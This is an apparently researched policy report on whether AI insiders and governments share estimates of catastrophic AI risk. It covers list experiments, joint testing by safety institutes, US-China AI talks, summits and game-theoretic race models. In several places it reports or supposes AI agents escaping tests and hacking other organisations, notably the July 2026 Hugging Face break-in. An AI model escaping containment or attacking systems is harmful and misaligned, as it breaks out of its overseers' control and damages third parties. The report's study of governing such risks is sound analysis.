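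Time reported that 11 of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The six who signed anonymously were all four current OpenAI employees and two of the seven former ones. One would expect this if people feared for their jobs, though the numbers are tiny. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

The letter is good evidence that some people felt pressure to keep quiet, but it reveals little about how much opinion went unspoken as a result. It doesn't show how many other employees agreed with it, or how likely the signatories thought a catastrophe was.

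Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed by the Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an employee who kept quiet about a chatbot's error rate would count along with one who feared human extinction. Even if the sample was representative, the 82% figure is weak evidence about silence on catastrophic risk.

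### When private conversations became public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*. The reaction inside Anthropic is some of the best evidence that employees had been saying more in private than in public.

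*Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article republished by the Straits Times, quotes messages from an internal company chat. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and called this a good thing. About a dozen employees of several companies told the newspaper about similar conversations in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

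Others then spoke under their own names. On the day of Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Three days later Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Connor Leahy, who lobbies for AI regulation at the nonprofit ControlAI, said people had previously been afraid of seeming too alarmist and called the change "a bit of a dam break".

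This looks like the chain reaction among the ten employees, with Coxon as the first to speak. But some people had also changed their minds. That July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Coxon said that incidents like this had increased his concern. If 20% of a company's staff were seriously worried in June and 40% in September, a rise in public warnings would partly reflect new fears, not just people voicing fears they already had. Researchers would need private estimates from both months to separate the two.

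The messages also come from people who chose to discuss Coxon's post, and colleagues who thought he was wrong may have said nothing. A similar problem affects a November 2026 Axios story, relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is enough to establish that the debate exists but not what share of several thousand employees is on each side.

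If the report is right, insiders also have information that other experts lack. Someone who has watched an unreleased model misbehave may be more worried than a professor who has seen only public models, even if both say what they think. Outsiders could wrongly conclude that one of them is being less honest.

### Do insiders exaggerate the danger?

Critics of the AI companies often suspect that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this clearly false. He points out that AI researchers outside the companies are worried too, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also thinks such a plot would be a very stupid way to make money.

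Altman's record supports the second point. He published his warning in February 2015, three months before he proposed the lab to Musk. In a 2026 post, he still listed losing control of the future to AI as one of the two ways things could go badly. However, a chief executive can sincerely believe in a danger and still choose the timing and remedy that suit the company, as Altman planned to do with the letter on regulation.

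The commercial argument is stronger for 2026 than for earlier years because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that talk of extinction would be terrible marketing, since it could lead politicians to pause the construction of data centres and make those share sales harder. Individuals have different incentives. A whistleblower can gain podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group, although the article accepts that this does not make the warning false.

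SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the employees Palisade Research interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

### What officials think

Governments matter more than individual experts for a shared risk assessment, but there is hardly any evidence of what officials privately believe about the risk. No account of a closed briefing, anonymised record of summit negotiations or memoir by a summit organiser appears to compare an official's private estimate with a public one.

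Public statements are weak evidence of what officials privately believe because they often serve several purposes at once. In November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. He also said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Listeners could read these remarks as either relaxed or wary. Written statements can also be incomplete. Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding about military AI, but neither government included it in a written statement after their talks.

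Even a leaked document could be misread, because officials may take a negotiating position for reasons other than their beliefs about the risk. Suppose a minister privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but tells her delegation to delete the word "catastrophic" from a summit declaration because she expects other countries to use it to justify limits on her country's companies. She has not lied about the risk, and no one could infer her estimate from her delegates' objection. She would be hiding her belief if she told her parliament that the danger was pure fantasy.

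The same caution applies to signatures on summit statements. China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks, and the United States did not sign the Paris statement. Either government could have privately agreed with everything the statement said about danger but objected to its likely consequences, the forum or the host. A government could also sign a warning that its officials thought exaggerated, to please an ally. To show that a government hid its beliefs, a historian would need an internal assessment of the risk itself, written at about the same time as a public statement that contradicted it.

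### Measuring the gap with a list experiment

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without telling anyone that they hold it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I would rather work at a university than a company". The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one: "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

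Suppose the first group accepts 1.8 statements on average and the second accepts 2.2.

share who accept the sensitive statement = 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, or 40%

The calculation works because randomly assigned groups should accept about the same number of harmless statements per person. If 40 of the 100 people in one group also accept the sensitive statement, they add 40 to the group's total, or 0.4 per person.

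The method depends on three assumptions. The groups must be alike, which random assignment makes likely if they are large. The extra statement must not change how people answer the other four. People must also count the sensitive statement truthfully, and they may not if the total would reveal their view. Someone who accepts all five statements has to answer "five", which shows that they accept the sensitive one, so researchers choose four harmless statements that few people would either all accept or all reject.

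The price of this privacy is a much larger sample, because the answers to the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, and each group has *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

| People in each group | Margin of error | Likely range if the estimate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±28 points | 12–68% |
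| 790 | ±10 points | 30–50% |
| 3,070 | ±5 points | 35–45% |

The middle row shows what AI Impacts would get if it split its latest 1,580 respondents into two groups. Reaching the precision in the last row would take about 6,140 respondents. At the survey's 10% response rate, the organisers would have to invite more than 61,000 researchers. A direct question could achieve the same precision with about 370 answers, but only if people answered honestly.

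The organisers could measure the gap between private and public answers by asking a third random group of researchers the sensitive question directly and telling them that their answers would appear under their names. If 25% of this group agreed, compared with 40% in the list experiment, about 15% of researchers would be hiding their concern. With 790 people in each group, the true figure could be from about 5% to 25%. If the named group agreed more often than the list experiment implied, researchers would be exaggerating their concern instead. The organisers would also have to report how many people refused to give their names, since the most cautious might drop out.

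AI Impacts could test for pluralistic ignorance with a simpler addition to its survey, asking respondents to guess what share of their colleagues put the risk at 10% or more. About half of respondents to the latest survey put it that high. If the average guess were 20%, researchers would be badly underestimating how many of their colleagues share this concern.

None of this would work for the officials who negotiate summit texts, because there are too few of them. A list experiment with one official from each of the 29 signatories at Bletchley Park would have a margin of error of about 70 percentage points.

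## Can joint testing or direct US-China talks do what large summits have not?

Neither joint testing nor direct US-China talks have yet given governments a common estimate of how likely severe harm from AI is. Government institutes from several countries have tested the same AI models together, mainly to learn how to test them. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they have published very little about how either will work. Both approaches are narrower than a summit declaration, so it should be easier to tell whether they achieve anything.

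### How a joint test works

In a joint test, institutes agree on a model and a set of tasks, and each runs the tasks on its own computers. They then compare scores and try to explain any differences. If British and Japanese teams both find that a model can complete 40 of 100 hacking exercises, officials in either country can be more confident that the result isn't one team's mistake.

Scores often differ, because they depend on how a team runs the test as well as on the model.

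| What can differ | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One team tells the model to make a plan before acting. | The model completes more tasks for that team. |
| Tools | One team gives the model software for scanning networks. | Some tasks are possible for one team and impossible for the other. |
| Language | A translator makes a dangerous request sound more polite. | The model refuses in one language and answers in another. |
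| Scoring | One team counts a partly useful answer as harmful. | The same answers produce different failure rates. |
| The model's setup | One team runs a compressed copy to save memory. | The copy performs slightly worse. |

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing any of the exercises each time it tries. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30%. Another team might allow five attempts and count an exercise as complete if any of them works:

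1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Neither team has made a mistake. The first figure is more relevant if a failed attack would alert the victim, and the second if an attacker can keep trying. But if governments had agreed on a threshold of 50%, the same model would be below it in one country and above it in the other. They would have to agree on the details of the test before they could apply a common threshold consistently.

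### The network of AI safety institutes

At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a separate statement committing them to create a network of AI safety institutes. Brookings reported that they wanted a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" for policymakers. By that autumn Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States had set up institutes. The institutes were not regulators, so they could not keep a model off the market even if they found that it had a dangerous ability.

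The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were those seven countries plus Australia, Kenya and the EU. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes.

Its first three joint exercises were modest in scope.

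| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages in Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | Small differences in method and in the model's setup can change the results. |
| February 2025 | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts | Safeguards vary between languages, and so does the reliability of automated scoring. |
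| July 2025 | AI agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

None of these exercises produced a common judgement of risk. The second came closest to a level 2 agreement, on what the evidence shows, because the institutes jointly found that a safeguard may work less well in some languages than in others. A government whose citizens mostly speak Swahili or Malay therefore cannot rely on a test carried out in English. Participants in the third said they were mainly studying the problems of testing agents rather than the models' abilities. The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not listed among the participants in the other two.

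Starting with methods makes sense, because governments cannot compare results until they know what caused the differences. Brookings argued in 2024 that the network would also need agreed risk thresholds to improve safety. Even identical scores would not produce that agreement, since governments can accept the same result and still set different thresholds.

The institutes also need access to the most important models before release, which only the developers can provide. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing. The order gives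 the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and it is unclear whether the institute's evaluations will be part of the scheme.

American officials could therefore learn about a severe risk that they are unable or unwilling to share. The process for deciding which models the scheme covers is classified, and an institute in Kenya or Japan has no right to join an American test. Both institutes in a joint exercise on an older public model could learn a great deal about testing methods while their governments learned little about models about to be released.

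China was not a founding member of the network. It was not clear why China stayed out of the Seoul Declaration, but Brookings suggested that it may have seen such arrangements as promoting a Western-centred view of AI governance. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative at a UN technology summit in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their ability to evaluate general-purpose models. If the network and this initiative develop different tests, governments could disagree about a model's abilities before they start to discuss the risk.

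### US-China talks before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's access to technology.

That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. This is an agreement at level 5, on what to do, but it covers one decision and includes no system for checking compliance. The two leaders could agree without a shared estimate of how likely an AI system was to start a nuclear war, because each could see that the possible harm was enormous and that keeping a person in charge had few drawbacks.

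### The Washington agreement

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

US and Chinese economic officials met in New York before the Washington summit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described a meeting just before the summit as the countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held talks in Geneva.

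The summit produced agreements on a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except in their terms and the date of the next meeting.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
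| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the Chinese government continued to write "artificial intelligence".

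If the talks progress, officials would have to agree on what "super intelligence" means before they could set a limit on it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far outperforms people, which does not yet exist. Under a looser definition, the limit could apply to every chatbot on the market.

The leaders' remarks were general. Xi called for the two countries to prevent misuse of AI and maintain human control over it, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He also said they should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which sounds like a complaint about American export controls. In the same account, Trump said AI bears on the future of humanity. That is stronger than his usual public position. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that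 he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But his remark comes from a Chinese summary, so it is weak evidence that the two leaders see the danger in the same way.

### What the incident channel could do

The channel could be useful even if the two governments never agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a power company in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers. A quick message explaining that the agent had escaped and how to stop it might prevent retaliation.

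The message would help only if Chinese officials had some reason to believe it. Imagine they think there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. They expect the US government to report every accident, and also to claim an accident after 20% of deliberate attacks. On receiving the message, they should raise the probability of an accident to:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

If they expected the US government to also claim an accident after every deliberate attack, the message would leave the probability at 50%. The two governments could make such messages more believable by agreeing in advance on what technical evidence to send, such as records of the agent's actions.

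The United States and China would also need to agree on when to use the channel. Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Reporting every escaped agent could produce many trivial alerts, while waiting for confirmed damage in the other country might mean alerting it too late. Officials would depend on AI companies to report quickly, since a company would often learn of an accident first.

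The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Chinese government listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel and did not connect the two. An AI incident that looked like a military attack could involve both, so officials would need to know which one to use.

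### Did the 2026 break-ins influence the talks?

In July 2026, agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, which gave governments a real example of the kind of incident the channel might cover. The timing makes it plausible that this and later incidents influenced the negotiators. But neither government's published text on the September agreement mentions an incident, and no official appears to have said publicly that a particular break-in led to the agreement.

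Journalists made the connection more directly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) linked the phrase "AI-related incidents" to an earlier story about six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by OpenAI's systems. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) instead says warnings from AI companies and their staff helped set the stage for the summit. In the week of the meeting, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats and newly discovered weaknesses. That resembles what Trump and Xi agreed, but US officials had already discussed early warnings with their Chinese counterparts the weekend before.

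The agreement might not have required the US government to tell China about the Hugging Face break-in, because an American company's agents attacked another American company. Chinese officials would still have had good reason to want the details, because a Chinese laboratory could make the same mistake with its own agents.

### Shenzhen and the "guardrails"

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would bring some of the institutes' work into the US-China talks.

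Joint testing could start with American and Chinese testers downloading the same open-weight model, running the same harmless tasks and comparing results, so neither side would have to reveal an unreleased system. Tests involving realistic cyberattacks or biological weapons would be harder to do together, since a good test can show the other side how to carry out an attack. Bessent did not announce any joint tests.

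Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That account does not mention guardrails, so it does not support BigGo's more specific claim. The White House had not yet published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

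The best evidence for an agreement is Trump's statement to reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The statement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, though, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

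These positions may be compatible. Trump could accept limits negotiated with Xi while rejecting rules from an international body. If so, direct talks could achieve something that the UN and the summits cannot, at least while he is president. But an intention to agree on guardrails is not yet agreement on what is intolerable (level 4), and it is less detailed than the Seoul ministers' promise to develop thresholds.

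It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Chinese officials saw infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

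### Bessent's claim about military AI

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. China's account of the meeting refers only to human control of AI in general.

Bessent had travelled with Trump and may have described the conversation accurately, but he gave two versions of what the leaders had agreed. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any" military decision, which would cover a drone choosing where to fly, and later to launching a "major military operation", which might cover only the start of a war.

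The word "involved" is just as vague. If a system proposes 300 targets an hour and an officer has to approve each one, she has 12 seconds per target, enough to press a button but not to check the evidence. Either government could still truthfully say that a human was involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

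Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be hard to check because an outsider who saw a missile launch could not tell whether a person or a program had decided to fire. The 2024 nuclear understanding has the same problem, but it names the decision that humans must control, and both governments have published it.

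### Competition and the meeting in Miami

The two governments also see each other as a source of AI risk. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On the day Trump and Xi met, new US rules took effect to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

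Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. One government's safety officials could see a test result as evidence of danger, while the other government's military could use it to measure a rival's progress. Each side therefore has a reason to withhold the information the other would need to reach the same assessment.

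Domestic politics may also limit what Trump can deliver. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA he expected US-China relations to become more competitive after the new Congress convened in January.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The most useful results for a shared assessment would be a written version of the military understanding, rules for using the incident channel and a date for the first exchange on testing methods. Trade may take up much of the meeting, because the leaders still have to finalise tariff cuts and decide what happens to their trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

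### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both countries are also building wider groups of partners. Pax Silica, launched by the US State Department in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of computer chips, rare earths and other things AI depends on. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

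China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials tentatively plan to base it in Shanghai and present it as a way for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency released an AI cooperation plan whose eight areas include "security governance", but most of the areas that Tanner and colleagues name concern development.

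Each group could support a shared risk assessment, although neither aims to produce one. Pax Silica's members include countries that are essential to the chip supply chain, so they could in principle refuse chips to a developer that ignored an agreed threshold. The Chinese-led organisation could train testers in countries that now have none.

Each group could develop its own view of what counts as safe. A government that depends on American chips or Chinese models has a reason to accept its supplier's assessment, even if its own experts have doubts. Agreement could then grow within each group while the United States and China disagreed more. A country that worked with both could help by running the same tests on American and Chinese models and publishing the results. Singapore is well placed to try, since it has led joint exercises in the institutes' network and brought researchers from American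 and Chinese companies together for the Singapore Consensus.

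## Can summits bring governments to a shared view of the risk?

Summits have helped governments name the same dangers and have led several to hire people to study them. They have not produced a common estimate of how likely severe harm is, and no host has a duty to finish the previous host's work. Even a common estimate would change what governments do only if it were high enough and each government expected its rivals to act on it too.

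### What summits do well

Summits set deadlines for companies and governments, which is why *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls them a "forcing function". At Seoul, for example, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. The memo also calls the first two summits successful, but its co-authors are partly judging their own work. Henry de Zoete, one of the main co-authors, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio is another co-author.

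The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley Park, but the gap has grown each time since, and Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi. At the rates the UN Scientific Panel reported, AI agents will be able to complete software tasks five to sixteen times as long by the end of those 16 months.

Summits bring a subject to the attention of presidents and prime ministers, who can overrule departments that would rather ignore it. Velasco and colleagues say this attention encouraged companies to take safety more seriously and strengthened their safety teams. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible, because an executive would find it awkward to cut a team whose work the company had just promised to a head of government.

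Institutions can outlast the attention that summits attract. In 2024 Brookings called the AI safety institutes the most concrete outcome of the Bletchley process, and that is still a fair judgement. The British and American institutes have each survived a change of government and of name. Both countries might have created them without a summit, but they announced them around the time of the Bletchley Park meeting, which suggests that its date influenced them.

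When governments sign a joint declaration, each also knows that the others have heard its position. The game theorist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people act together for this reason. Two governments may both be worried about AI, and each may have heard privately that the other is. But if neither knows that the other has heard, neither can be confident that the other will act. If both state their concern publicly, each knows that the other has heard it.

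Summits could also work more slowly, through experts. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should try to achieve. Officials who don't understand a technical problem ask these specialists for advice. Some of the specialists take government posts, and policies in different countries become more similar because the people writing them share the same beliefs. In Haas's earlier study of efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, governments that gave marine scientists and ecologists more influence came to support stronger pollution controls.

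The AI summits have started to build such a network. Institutes test models together, and 29 countries nominated advisers to the latest *International AI Safety Report*. But unlike the specialists Haas described, the experts in Field's survey did not share a theory of the problem. If one government's advisers saw AI as a controllable tool and another's saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, their advice could increase the disagreement between the two governments.

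### The objections to summits

Each summit's host chooses the agenda, so the subject can change before work on the previous one is finished. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the Paris organisers relegated discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* to a back room, and that participants had to present companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet add in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) that the official programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised those frameworks at Seoul. The host did not make use of the deadline for the frameworks, though it had prompted at least some companies to act.

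Velasco and colleagues defend some of the host's freedom to set the agenda. A president who can use a summit to promote national priorities has a reason to host it and persuade other leaders to come, and might do neither if someone else set the agenda. A fixed agenda also would not have removed pressure from powerful guests. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the Paris statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign it.

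Critics also complain that the texts are too vague to matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh described a leaked version of the Paris statement as "vague, fluffy" and lacking firm commitments. Stuart Russell, however, called the New Delhi text's commitments "not completely inconsequential", as Dawn (2026) reported. He thought the most important thing was that there were any commitments at all. The summit texts have become less precise, from the Seoul ministers' list of dangerous capabilities to a declaration without the word "risk", although a vague agreement can become more precise at later meetings.

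Nobody is officially responsible for following up after a summit. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to the 2025 memo, that informal structures and an improvised secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, undertakes in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track past and future summit commitments. It can embarrass a government that breaks a commitment, but it cannot make the next host discuss the breach.

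However, a secretariat does not guarantee that a forum will last. Four UN bodies jointly provide a secretariat for the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026), but Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. The summits have no General Assembly mandate to renew, and governments have already chosen hosts for the next two.

Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit open to everyone may agree on very little, while a small one may look like a club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world. The Bletchley signatories included rivals and developing countries and still agreed on a strong statement, so a compromise is possible. But 28 countries are too few to claim to speak for the world and may be too many to negotiate a technical threshold.

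Rivalry is the most serious objection, because better organisation would not remove it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Governments could then agree completely on the risk and still race each other to develop AI.

### Would a shared estimate change what governments do?

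*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, with results just as bad for the United States. A government that cares above all about its own survival would build the system. Chinese officials who accepted the same estimates could reason the same way about the United States.

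A simple game shows when this reasoning holds. Two states, A and B, each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to build the most powerful AI or hold back until they have better safeguards. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. But if either races, both also lose *D*, the expected damage from an AI catastrophe. Each cell of the table lists State A's result first.

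| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | −*D*, 4 − *D* |
| **State A races** | 4 − *D*, −*D* | 1 − *D*, 1 − *D* |

If *D* is 0.5, racing is always the better choice. Racing gives a state 3.5 instead of 3 if the other state restrains itself, and 0.5 instead of −0.5 if the other state races. Both states therefore race and get 0.5 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view of AI development, which it attributes to people who favour racing.

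If *D* is 2, racing against a state that restrains itself yields 2, less than the 3 from restraint. Against a state that races, racing is still better, because it yields −1 instead of −2. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does, as is the case whenever *D* is above 1, so mutual restraint can last if each expects it of the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

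A shared estimate of the risk can make governments willing to restrain themselves if it is high enough. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do damage of 20 to each state on the game's scale. A government that puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% expects damage of 0.2 and races. One that puts it at 10% expects damage of 2 and is willing to restrain itself if its rival does too. The threshold is 5%, so two governments that both raised their estimates from 1% to 3% would agree on the risk and still race.

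One sceptical government is enough to prevent restraint. If State A puts the risk at 10% and State B puts it at 1%, State B will race whatever State A does. State A can see this, so it will race too. So agreement among many countries may achieve little if it leaves out a main developer of AI.

More accurate science could make matters worse. Suppose both governments believe the probability is 10% and restrain themselves, but a report then convinces them that it is 3%. The expected damage, *D*, falls to 0.6, so each has a reason to race, and each ends up with 0.4 instead of 3. They could prevent this by agreeing on a penalty for racing. Any penalty above 0.4 would make restraint worthwhile again for a state that trusted its rival.

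Trust is the other requirement. If *p* is the probability that the other state restrains itself, the expected results are:

restraint = 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*D*

racing = 3*p* + 1 − *D*

Restraint is better when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ *D*.

| Expected damage (*D*) | How confident a state must be that its rival will restrain itself |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | More than 80% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 4 | More than 25% |
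| 10 | More than 10% |

Governments that fear the damage from a race can therefore cooperate with less trust in each other. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about inspections, which they think could be far from perfect and still be adequate if both governments regarded a race as extremely dangerous. If the governments thought the damage only slightly greater than the gain from racing, each would need to be nearly certain that the other would not race.

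A summit declaration provides little of this assurance by itself. A state that plans to race still gains 3 if its rival holds back, so it has as much reason to sign a promise of restraint as an honest state does. A government that breaks a public promise loses some of its reputation, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that the loss from breaking any realistic promise could outweigh a threat to the state's survival. Inspections, by contrast, leave the rewards unchanged but let each state see whether the other is racing, so neither can expect to race alone for long.

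Inspections must also reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word without exposing its military secrets, a problem that Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could check on superintelligence projects, because they expect such a project to need enormous data centres that other countries could observe. They concede that checking would become harder if developers could spread the work across many sites or needed much less computing power.

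### Which assumptions matter most?

The result depends heavily on the benefits of winning a race. If racing alone were worth 3 instead of 4, any expected damage would make mutual restraint possible. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate those benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A government convinced that the winner will dominate the world would put the benefits much higher, and would have to expect much more damage before mutual restraint became possible.

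Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed game to calculate such thresholds. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology and nothing for the loser, their formulas give three results:

- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6, both states race.
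- If it would cost between 1.6 and 8.9, each should pause if it expects the other to pause.
- If it would cost more than 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does.

If the loser still received 30% of the benefits, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Reducing the loss from coming second can therefore help in the same way as raising estimates of the danger. So agreements to share AI's benefits are somewhat relevant to severe risk, provided they reassure the countries most likely to race.

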